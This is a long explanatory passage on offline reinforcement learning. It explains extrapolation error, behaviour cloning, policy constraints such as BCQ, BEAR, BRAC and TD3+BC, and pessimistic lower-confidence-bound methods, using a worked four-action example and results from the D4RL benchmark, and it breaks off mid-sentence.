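# Offline reinforcement learning: staying close to all the data or favouring its high-reward part

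## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why does it go wrong without restraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the program learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and the rewards that followed. This is most appealing where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. A hospital, for instance, has years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained program try out drugs on patients. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this example, along with robots and customer-service dialogue, in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

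Such datasets usually mix good decisions with bad ones, so the central choice in the field is whether a learner should stay close to all the data or favour the part that earned high reward. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they fine-tune a model on a fixed collection of answers.

### Basic terms

At each step the learner observes a state (in the hospital, a patient's symptoms and test results) and picks an action (a treatment). It then receives a reward, which is a number scoring the immediate outcome, and observes the next state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish, here one patient's course of treatment. Its return is the sum of its rewards. Most formulas give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

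A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the dataset. If twenty doctors treated the patients, $\pi_\beta$ is a mixture of their policies. Often the records are the only information the learner has about $\pi_\beta$.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in that state, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average choice.

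Algorithms commonly estimate Q-values with the Bellman update. It moves the estimate for a recorded action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Q-learning, the best-known version, assumes that the best available action comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions possible there. Each estimate is calculated partly from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. In large problems, a neural network estimates the Q-values, and it gives a number for any state and action, whether or not the dataset contains them.

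### Copying the record

The simplest way to get a policy out of a dataset ignores rewards altogether. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on the recorded actions. It picks the policy that makes those actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i|s_i)$$

When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, a common variant minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, as in *Expert or not?* (2025). With only a few distinct actions, the log-likelihood is highest when the policy chooses each action in a state as often as it appears there in the data. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the behaviour policy this way, dividing the number of times an action was taken in a state by the number of times that state occurs.

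Cloning inherits the quality of its data, and its errors can compound even when every recorded action is optimal. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the dataset. One error can lead it to a state outside the dataset, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies and it may keep erring until the end. Levine and colleagues show that over $H$ steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the clone could act and then train on an expert's labels for the states it reached, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H^2\epsilon$ is 10 mistakes and $H\epsilon$ is 0.1.

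### One state, a hundred records

A small invented example illustrates the alternatives. It has one state and four possible actions, each trajectory ends after one action, and the dataset contains 100 records.

| Action | Times recorded | Average recorded reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | none | 0 |

Behaviour cloning chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, so its average reward is $0.90 \times 0.2 + 0.09 \times 0.6 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.237$. Relative to that average, A has an advantage of −0.037, making it slightly worse than average even though it accounts for 90% of the data, while B has an advantage of +0.363.

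Choosing the action with the best recorded average means choosing C, whose average is high because of one lucky reward. This earns 0.3, which is more than cloning earns but only half of what B would earn.

A fitted value model can do worse than either, because it may pick D. The dataset has nothing on D, so the data can't tell us whether the model's value for it is right. If the model is a plain table, D keeps its initial value, because Q-learning on a fixed dataset never updates the entry for an absent action, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Starting the table at 0 is safe here because the recorded rewards are all positive, but starting it at 2 makes the policy choose D, whose reward is 0. With a neural network, the programmer can't even control D's value by choosing where it starts, since training on A, B and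 C also changes the output for D.

### Why Q-learning fails on fixed data

The Bellman update makes this problem worse in real tasks, which have many steps. Training draws a recorded step from the dataset: a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward and a next state $s'$. The state $s'$ was actually reached, but the maximum in the update runs over every action possible there, including those that nobody took in $s'$. For those actions, the network's output is extrapolation. Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Missing actions are its plainest cause, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two others. A finite dataset misrepresents how often an action leads to each next state, and training weights each step by its frequency in the data, which may leave the network inaccurate on the actions that the new policy prefers.

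Taking the maximum then favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose a state offers 100 untried actions, all worth 0, and the network's errors about them follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors cancel on average, but the largest will typically be about 0.75, and the maximum returns that value. An estimate of 0.75 would be enough to outrank B in the state with actions A to D.

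In online learning, an agent that overestimates the value of an action tries it, receives a poor reward, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help, because it encourages the agent to explore. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot try the action, so the overestimate remains.

It also travels. The inflated value for $a'$ enters the training target for $a$ in $s$, a pair that the dataset does contain. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as an inequality:

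$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The total error $\zeta_k$ after $k$ rounds of updating is at most that round's new error $\delta_k$ plus the previous round's largest error at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. Suppose the 100-record state comes at the end of a chain of ten steps with no reward, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the network's estimate for D is 1.5. The first state in the chain then gets a value of about 1.36 instead of the correct 0.54, even though the dataset covers every step of the chain.

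This can happen even when the dataset contains only optimal behaviour, as a two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, action $a_0$ gives no reward and leads back to $s_0$. The best policy alternates between the two actions. They apply kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over its recorded uses in similar states. Each action appears only once in the data, so the method gives it the same value in both states, about 50.3 for $a_1$ and 49.7 for $a_0$ at a discount factor of 0.99. It therefore picks $a_1$ in both states, collects the reward once, and then stays in $s_1$ earning nothing.

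Recent work still supports this diagnosis. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the maximisation "dangerous offline", and *SMAC* (2026) treats errors in value estimation as the main problem for offline methods.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the damage with DDPG, then a leading algorithm, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high estimates. Their main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second learned from that data, acting only in tests. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

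In one experiment, an agent learned from the million steps that another agent had stored over its whole training, with heavy random noise added to the other agent's actions for variety. In a second experiment, the agent learned from a million steps collected by a fully trained expert. Both times, it did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. On the expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

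The most surprising result was that the passive agent did far worse than the active one in every trial, even though the two trained side by side on the same stored data with the same algorithm and architecture. Only the active agent's actions added to the dataset, so only its mistakes were corrected.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm, on expert data from a simulated running robot. The actual returns were negative, while the predicted values were enormous. Enlarging the dataset did not close the gap, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause. In such runs, returns typically improve at first and then fall sharply, which Levine and colleagues call "unlearning".

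Passive learners can fail even without bootstrapping. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the side-by-side experiment on 57 Atari video games and again found that the passive learner generally failed. When they gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets, its overestimation vanished, but it still failed to learn to play well in all except the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and kept training the copy on the original's play. The copy's performance quickly collapsed, even when they trained it by plain regression on observed returns, which involves no bootstrapping.

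So bootstrapping amplifies the failure, but the root cause is a flexible network extrapolating to actions that the data barely cover. In the 100-record example, a fitted model can choose D even though there is no next state to bootstrap from. In the Atari experiments, training the passive agent partly on its own experience helped most. Replacing 10 to 20 per cent of its training data with steps it had generated itself shrank the gap substantially, and replacing half removed it. An offline learner, by definition, cannot collect such data.

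Unrestrained learning can work on some fixed datasets. Fujimoto and colleagues report that DDPG learned two toy control tasks from 5,000 steps of random behaviour, because random actions covered those small problems well. Levine and colleagues cite a Q-learning system that learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably. The danger depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take.

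### How far to leave the data, and which data to stay near

The advice to stay close to the data involves two decisions. The first is how far the policy may depart from the data, which in the example determines whether it can choose D. The second is which part of the data it should stay close to. A policy that chooses each action as often as it appears in the data earns 0.237, while one that always chooses B earns 0.6, even though both use only recorded actions.

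Policy constraints, which penalise or limit departures from the behaviour policy, mainly address the first decision. So does pessimism, which lowers the value estimates of actions with little evidence. Weighting the records by reward addresses the second. The two decisions can't be made entirely separately, because strongly favouring high recorded reward leads to action C, which has only one record.

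### D4RL and its score

Much of the evidence on both decisions comes from the benchmark *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of fixed datasets, typically of about a million steps, each paired with a simulator for testing the finished policy. The most used datasets involve simulated walking robots and come in several grades. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a policy whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training that policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and inferior data in equal parts. Other datasets test stitching, or combining good parts of different trajectories. For example, if one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner should be able to get from A to C.

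To compare tasks with different reward scales, Fu and colleagues normalise each result:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

Random actions score 0 and a reference expert scores 100, though results can fall outside that range. Their first results include behaviour cloning and SAC run offline with no restraint, each averaged over three seeds:

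| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Unrestrained SAC |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| hopper-medium | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.6 |
| halfcheetah-random | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| maze2d-umaze | 3.8 | 88.2 |

On the medium data, which come from one policy and contain few alternatives to its usual actions, copying easily beats the unrestrained learner. The random data contain little worth copying, and the unrestrained learner scores higher on all three robots, though only narrowly on two of them. In the small maze, the recorded trips head for randomly chosen goals, so a cloned policy wanders, while a learner that uses reward can combine parts of different trips into a route to the right place. This advantage doesn't carry over to the two larger mazes, where cloning scores slightly higher.

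The benchmark is still in use. *Minari* (2026), which describes a public library of reinforcement-learning datasets, lists 31 from D4RL among the library's 338. D4RL scores are hard to compare across tasks because the reference for a score of 100 changes. For the walking robots, it is the performance of a SAC agent trained online. For the simple mazes, it is the performance of the hand-written controller that collected the data. For the harder mazes, in which a four-legged robot has to walk to the goal, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. The same score on two tasks can therefore represent quite different levels of skill.

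## How do methods keep a policy close to all the recorded behaviour?

A policy constraint puts a price on leaving the data. The learner still looks for actions with high estimated values, but it subtracts a penalty that grows as its policy $\pi$ departs from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - w\,\mathrm{Div}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

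The states $s$ come from the dataset. Div is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the constraint. At $w=0$ the learner is unconstrained, and at a very large $w$ it does little except copy the recorded behaviour. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this template to compare earlier methods and called it BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic). Most of those methods differ in which divergence they use and where they apply it.

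### Forward and reverse KL

The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Forward KL averages over the recorded actions and is infinite if the policy never takes one of them. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions and is infinite if the policy ever takes one that the behaviour policy never takes. In the 100-record example, where the data contain A 90 times, B nine times, C once and D never, the two directions give very different values, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

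| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the data | 0 | 0 | 0.237 |
| Always A | infinite | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Always B | infinite | 2.41 | 0.6 |
| Always C | infinite | 4.61 | 0.3 |
| Always D | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Half the time as the data, half the time D | 0.69 | infinite | 0.12 |

Always choosing B has a reverse KL of $\log(1/0.09)$, or about 2.41, but an infinite forward KL because it never chooses A or C. Forward KL has the opposite weakness, as the last row shows. It is only 0.69 for a policy that spends half its time on an untried action, because that policy still takes every action in the data some of the time.

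Behaviour cloning maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions. This minimises forward KL, which equals a term that depends only on the data minus that average. A forward-KL penalty therefore pushes the policy to imitate the whole dataset, and in the example nine-tenths of its weight is on A. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the policy can drop A altogether and incur only a finite penalty, but it cannot choose D at any $w$ above zero. BRAC's KL penalty uses reverse KL.

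Reverse KL protects less against C, the action with one lucky record. If the learner uses the recorded averages as its values and $w$ is 0.1, always choosing C scores $1.0 - 0.46 = 0.54$ after the penalty, compared with 0.36 for always choosing B.

*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) applies reverse KL to whole trajectories. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the total penalty is the sum of the per-step terms. A policy that takes an action with a 9 per cent probability in the data ten times in a row incurs a penalty of about 24 nats, even though all of those actions are in the data. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's recorded probability by an exponential function of its value, so an action with a recorded probability of zero also has zero probability under that policy.

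### BCQ: choosing among plausible actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to address extrapolation error, restricts the actions the policy can choose from instead of adding a penalty term. A generative model trained on the dataset samples $n$ actions typical of each state. A second network can adjust each action by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. The Bellman update also takes its maximum over actions generated this way, which keeps most untried actions out of the training targets.

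BCQ is behaviour cloning when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals grows without limit and the adjustments widen to the full action range. In the earlier 100-record state, with a perfect generative model, no adjustment and the recorded averages as Q-values, the average reward is 0.237 with one proposal, 0.43 with ten and 0.50 with thirty. It falls to 0.30 with a thousand, because C is then almost always among the proposals and BCQ chooses it for its lucky recorded reward.

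Fujimoto and colleagues analyse a simple version that stores its values in a table and takes the maximum only over actions recorded in each state. They prove that if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories, this version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy therefore does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof needs determinism so that one record is enough to learn what an action does in a given state. Where outcomes vary, a single record can be misleading, as C's is.

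In robot experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every test, using the same settings throughout. The most informative test used 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, while cloning and the unrestrained learners did poorly. Plain cloning did best when the expert data had no added noise.

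Kumar and colleagues later found that BCQ performed less well on mediocre data, where its results were often similar to those of behaviour cloning. It also did badly on data from a random policy. They concluded that its constraint was too tight.

### BEAR: matching the support

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) is based on a distinction between two kinds of constraint. A distribution constraint keeps the policy's action probabilities near the recorded frequencies, while a support constraint limits only which actions the policy may take, not their probabilities. If the recorded behaviour is close to uniformly random, a tight distribution constraint forces the policy to act at random too, even where the data are good enough to identify the best action.

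Strictly, the support is every action with non-zero probability, but Kumar and colleagues allow only actions whose recorded probability is at least $\epsilon$. In the example, setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows only A, for a reward of 0.2. At 0.05 the learner can choose between A and B, and it picks B for a reward of 0.6. At 0.005 it can also take C, and its reward falls to 0.3.

Their theory expresses the same trade-off for longer tasks. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner may choose from. In the long run, its average shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

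$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\kappa(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,b(\Pi)\right]$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error that an update adds at the worst allowed policy, and $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the recorded states. It equals 1 if the only allowed policy is the one that produced the data, and it can be infinite if some allowed policy leaves the support. The last term, $b(\Pi)$, is the loss from excluding the optimal policy. Enlarging $\Pi$ raises $\kappa$ and lowers $b$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100, so in the worst case small value errors reduce the return far more than a moderately tight constraint does.

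With continuous actions, a program cannot list the support. BEAR approximates it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a sample of the policy's actions with a sample of recorded ones by measuring the similarity between pairs of actions. With small samples, MMD barely distinguishes the recorded frequencies from an even spread over the same actions, so it serves as a rough test of support. Kumar and colleagues found that samples of four or five actions worked best.

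In the BEAR paper's experiments, BEAR was the only method that learned well from both random and optimal data, and it beat BCQ by wide margins on data from half-trained policies. Replacing MMD with KL divergence lowered performance on the data from half-trained policies, even with the KL version tuned by hand.

### BRAC: does the choice of divergence matter?

Wu and colleagues could not confirm that advantage. They used four simulated walking robots and five datasets for each, collected by a half-trained policy with various kinds of added noise. For every variant, they searched over six learning rates and five constraint strengths. MMD, two ways of estimating KL, and the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other) performed about equally well. The researchers also briefly tried divergences designed to match support and saw no clear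 benefit.

They suggest that the disagreement may arise because researchers tune a method with MMD and then swap in KL without retuning, which makes KL look worse than it is. They also found that BEAR's constraint did not work as intended. BEAR raises the penalty weight automatically whenever the policy exceeds its limit, and in their runs the weight kept rising because the policy almost always exceeded the limit. In effect, BEAR was applying a heavy fixed penalty. Using a fixed weight instead worked slightly better.

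BRAC also compares applying the penalty only in the policy update with applying it in the Bellman target as well. The second option lowers a state's estimated value if the policy is likely to stray from the recorded behaviour after reaching it. This usually worked slightly better but was more sensitive to settings.

Tuning mattered more than any of these choices, which is a problem for an offline method. Wu and colleagues chose the best settings by running policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. They also tested whether the learned Q-values could guide the choice, but found them a poor indicator of actual performance. For other datasets, Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list earlier published BRAC scores. These total 284 across 15 D4RL datasets, compared with the 595 that Fujimoto and Gu obtained by cloning. BRAC fell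 behind on the datasets with expert behaviour and scored higher than cloning on the rest combined.

### TD3+BC and ReBRAC: one added term, and many details

Fujimoto and Gu asked how little they could add to an existing algorithm. They started with TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Its policy outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ for each state. Their method, TD3+BC, adds the squared distance between that action and the recorded one:

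$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda\,Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big) - \big(a_i-\pi(s_i)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q|}$$

The scaling in $\lambda$ matters because Q-values can be any size, depending on the task's rewards, while the squared distance cannot exceed 4 for an action between −1 and 1. Without scaling, multiplying the rewards by a hundred would make the constraint a hundred times weaker. Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the first term around $\alpha$ on every task, and Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5 throughout. A larger $\alpha$ loosens the constraint. The only other change was to rescale the state measurements.

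TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on those 15 datasets, about the same as the best rival's 975 and far above cloning. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than two hours for that rival. On some tasks, scores fell when $\alpha$ was set to 1, which favours imitation, or to 4, which favours the Q-values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the method as a strong baseline.

For every offline method that Fujimoto and Gu tested, including their own, the worst of ten test episodes was often far below the average. Performance also swung from one late stage of training to the next. A policy that TD3 had trained online did not have these problems.

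Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the field's later progress came from incidental design choices. Their version, ReBRAC, keeps the squared distance but applies it to both the policy and the Bellman target, with a separate weight for each. Each network has three hidden layers instead of two, and the Q-networks normalise the signals between layers. ReBRAC also uses larger training batches for the walking robots and a discount factor of 0.999 in the mazes. They tuned ReBRAC and the original TD3+BC by the same procedure, choosing settings on four random seeds and testing on ten new ones.

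| D4RL tasks | Tuned TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 81.2 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (6 datasets) | 28.7 | 76.8 |
| Robotic hand (12 datasets) | 49.9 | 58.6 |

On the two largest mazes, tuned TD3+BC scored zero, while ReBRAC scored 60 and 54. On the walking tasks, two well-known algorithms built on quite different principles averaged 72.9 and 73.6. Those averages were much closer to TD3+BC's than ReBRAC's was, even though ReBRAC shares TD3+BC's basic idea. A small lead for a new offline algorithm is therefore weak evidence for its underlying principle, unless the algorithms it was compared with had the same networks and tuning.

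### One weight for every state

The methods above usually apply the same weight in every state, which is a problem when the recorded actions vary widely in some states and hardly at all in others. Suppose that doctors on one hospital ward all prescribe the same drug, while those on another divide their prescriptions evenly among ten drugs, one of which is much better. Always prescribing the better drug on the second ward has a reverse KL of $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats. The weight must be small to allow that, but a small weight gives little protection on the first ward against a wrong estimate for a drug that nobody prescribed. A weight large enough for the first ward keeps prescriptions on the second almost evenly divided among the ten drugs.

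*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) identifies this as a central failure of distribution constraints, both in theory and in experiments. Its method, ReDS, reweights the data so that a distribution constraint behaves like a support constraint. The policy can then concentrate on one action in states where the data contain many, but must stay with the usual action in states where the data contain only one. ReDS needs extra computation because it has to learn an additional distribution.

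This helps to explain why Wu and colleagues saw no benefit from matching support. They suggest that the noise in their data produced more variety in the states than in the actions within any one state. They expected the distinction to matter more in problems with few states. The noise was also the same kind everywhere, so a single weight may have suited all the states reasonably well.

Both kinds of constraint compare the policy only with actions taken in the same state. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this restriction. Its method finds the recorded state–action pair nearest to the current state and the policy's proposed action, then pulls the policy towards the action in that pair. This lets the policy use a good action from a similar state. A setting controls how much weight differences between states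 receive. The method reduces to cloning when the weight is large and allows any action recorded in any state when it is zero.

### What happens as the constraint loosens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SelfBC*, trained TD3+BC repeatedly, each time with a weaker penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The weaker the penalty, the further the final policy moved from those actions. Its score first rose, because the policy no longer had to imitate mediocre behaviour, and then fell, often because training collapsed.

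The 100-record example shows how a penalty can fail suddenly. In practice, a trained network estimates the behaviour policy and typically gives every action at least a small probability, so the infinite penalty on D becomes finite. If the estimated probability is one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 nats before it is multiplied by $w$. Suppose the Q-network wrongly values D at 1.5. At $w = 0.1$, D scores 0.12 after the penalty, which is too low for the policy to choose it. At $w = 0.05$, D scores 0.81, ahead of C at 0.77 and B at 0.48, so the policy switches to D even though its true value is zero.

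Keeping a policy fairly close to the data does not guarantee stable values. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can still diverge when the policy update includes a penalty. To prevent this, it adds a second penalty on how steeply the Q-network's output changes.

Liu and colleagues blame the constraint's fixed target, since TD3+BC pulls the policy back towards the original data however much the policy has improved. SelfBC instead pulls the policy towards a slow-moving average of the policy's own recent versions, starting from a policy trained with an ordinary constraint. On six datasets of mediocre behaviour, SelfBC scored 83.2 on average, compared with 63.1 for TD3+BC and 79.4 for ReBRAC. If the average moved too quickly, however, the policy soon drifted far from the data and its score fell. The moving target slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the policy can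 go, so someone still has to decide how fast the target should move and when to stop.

Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list adjusting conservatism during use as an open problem. The right level of conservatism depends on the quality and variety of the data, and on how accurate the Q-network is outside the data, which is hard to check with a fixed dataset.

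### Longer histories and more flexible policies

Some recent methods define closeness differently. Kim and Sreenath use a learned model of the environment to generate imaginary trajectories that supplement a small dataset. Each imaginary step may look plausible while the sequence as a whole becomes impossible, so their method compares the last few steps, taken together, with similar stretches of real data and stops the simulation when the match becomes poor. With 100 recorded episodes of a simulated running robot, this raised the score from about 67 to 88, compared with about 93 from training on all 1,000 episodes.

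Other methods change the kind of policy, because minimising squared distance pulls a policy towards the average recorded action, which may be one that nobody took, as Liu and colleagues show. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer fully left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer fully right (+1). Driving straight at it (0) has an average squared distance of 1 from the recorded actions, while steering fully left or right has an average of 2. TD3+BC uses squared distance as its penalty, so the penalty is lowest for driving into the obstacle.

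A flow-based policy can represent both habits. It learns a velocity that carries each sample of random noise towards a recorded action, so some samples end at left and others at right. The usual versions are slow because they take several steps to produce an action. In *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a variant that learns the average velocity over the whole path and produces an action in one step. They report that earlier one-step methods still depend heavily on the penalty weight, so a more flexible policy had not removed the need to tune it.

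Pang and colleagues drop the penalty in their method for teams of cooperating agents. A Q-network estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and the program labels the action 1 if the advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The flow model learns to imitate the recorded actions given their labels, and in use it always receives the label 1. The researchers report results comparable to those of leading methods. Imitation keeps the policy near the data, and the labels steer it towards the better part. The policy's quality therefore depends on whether the Q-network's estimates give the recorded actions the correct labels.

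## How does pessimism about untried actions differ from copying the data?

A policy constraint penalises an action for being rare in the data, whereas pessimism lowers an action's estimated value according to how little evidence there is about it. A pessimistic learner then chooses the action with the highest value after this reduction, so it can choose a rare action if that action has enough good records.

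### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The simplest version scores each action by its average recorded reward $\hat r(a)$, minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of records $n(a)$ grows:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

The score is a lower confidence bound (LCB), a value that the true average probably exceeds. The square root is there because the chance error in an average shrinks at that rate, so four times as many records halve it. With $c = 0.8$, the 100-record example gives these scores:

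| Action | Records | Average recorded reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.116 |
| B | 9 | 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | none | unlimited | ruled out |

The rule chooses B and earns 0.6, although B makes up only 9 per cent of the data. It rejects C because C's high average comes from a single record. Prudencio and colleagues point out that good behaviour is hard to distinguish from lucky behaviour when outcomes vary, and the penalty is a direct attempt to distinguish them.

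A KL penalty depends on each action's share of the records, not on the number of records, so it doesn't shrink when the dataset grows and the shares stay the same. A policy that always chooses B has a reverse KL of 2.41 whether B accounts for nine records out of 100 or 9,000 out of 100,000. The LCB penalty on B, however, falls from 0.267 in the smaller dataset to 0.008 in the larger one.

The rule chooses C when $c$ is below 0.6 and A when it is above about 1.75. For rewards between 0 and 1, setting $c$ to 0.8 guarantees only that each action's score has at least a 72 per cent chance of lying below that action's true average. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter penalty, meant to make the guarantee hold for all the actions at once. In the example, this penalty sets $c$ at about 1.83, and the rule narrowly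 chooses A. With 1,000 records in the same proportions and with the same averages, the rule with this penalty chooses B, which scores 0.38 against 0.13 for A. Cloning would behave the same on both datasets.

### Why only the good policy needs good coverage

Suppose every action's true average lies within its penalty of the recorded average. Then the chosen action's true average is at least its score. That score is at least as high as the best action's score, which is below the best action's true average by at most twice that action's penalty. The loss from choosing the wrong action is therefore also at most twice the penalty on the best action. In the example, this limit is $2 \times 0.267$, or 0.53. It would fall to 0.05 with 900 records of B, and it does not depend on the number of records of A, C and D.

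Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this argument to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. If each penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, the total loss satisfies

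$$\text{loss} \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The expectation follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so only the states and actions which that policy visits contribute.

Without the penalty, a second source of loss is the tendency to pick overestimated actions, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. The penalty removes this loss, leaving only the loss from uncertainty about the optimal policy, which no algorithm can remove.

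The result assumes only that the dataset comes from the environment in question. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues replace the count with a measure of how much data lies in the same direction as the action's features, so records of similar actions also reduce the penalty. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. They prove that no method can improve on their algorithm in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

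### Measuring coverage with C*

Rashidinejad and colleagues express coverage as a single number:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of time the optimal policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that state and action. $C^*$ is 1 if the data come from the optimal policy and grows as the data contain less of what that policy would do. In the example, $C^*$ is $1/0.09$, or about 11. Much of the earlier theory used the largest such ratio over all policies, which is infinite in the example because some policy could choose D.

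$C^*$ measures how well the data covers individual steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose a task has ten steps, the best action at each makes up 9 per cent of the data, and every action leads to the same next state. $C^*$ is then about 11, even though the chance that any one recorded trajectory contains all ten best actions is about one in 30 billion. Stitching can still combine the good steps from different trajectories. If a wrong action at any step led permanently to different states, $C^*$ would be about 30 billion.

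Rashidinejad and colleagues then ask how fast the loss shrinks with the number of records $N$. For tasks with at least two states and a single decision in each trajectory, which researchers call contextual bandits, the LCB rule's expected loss is of the order of

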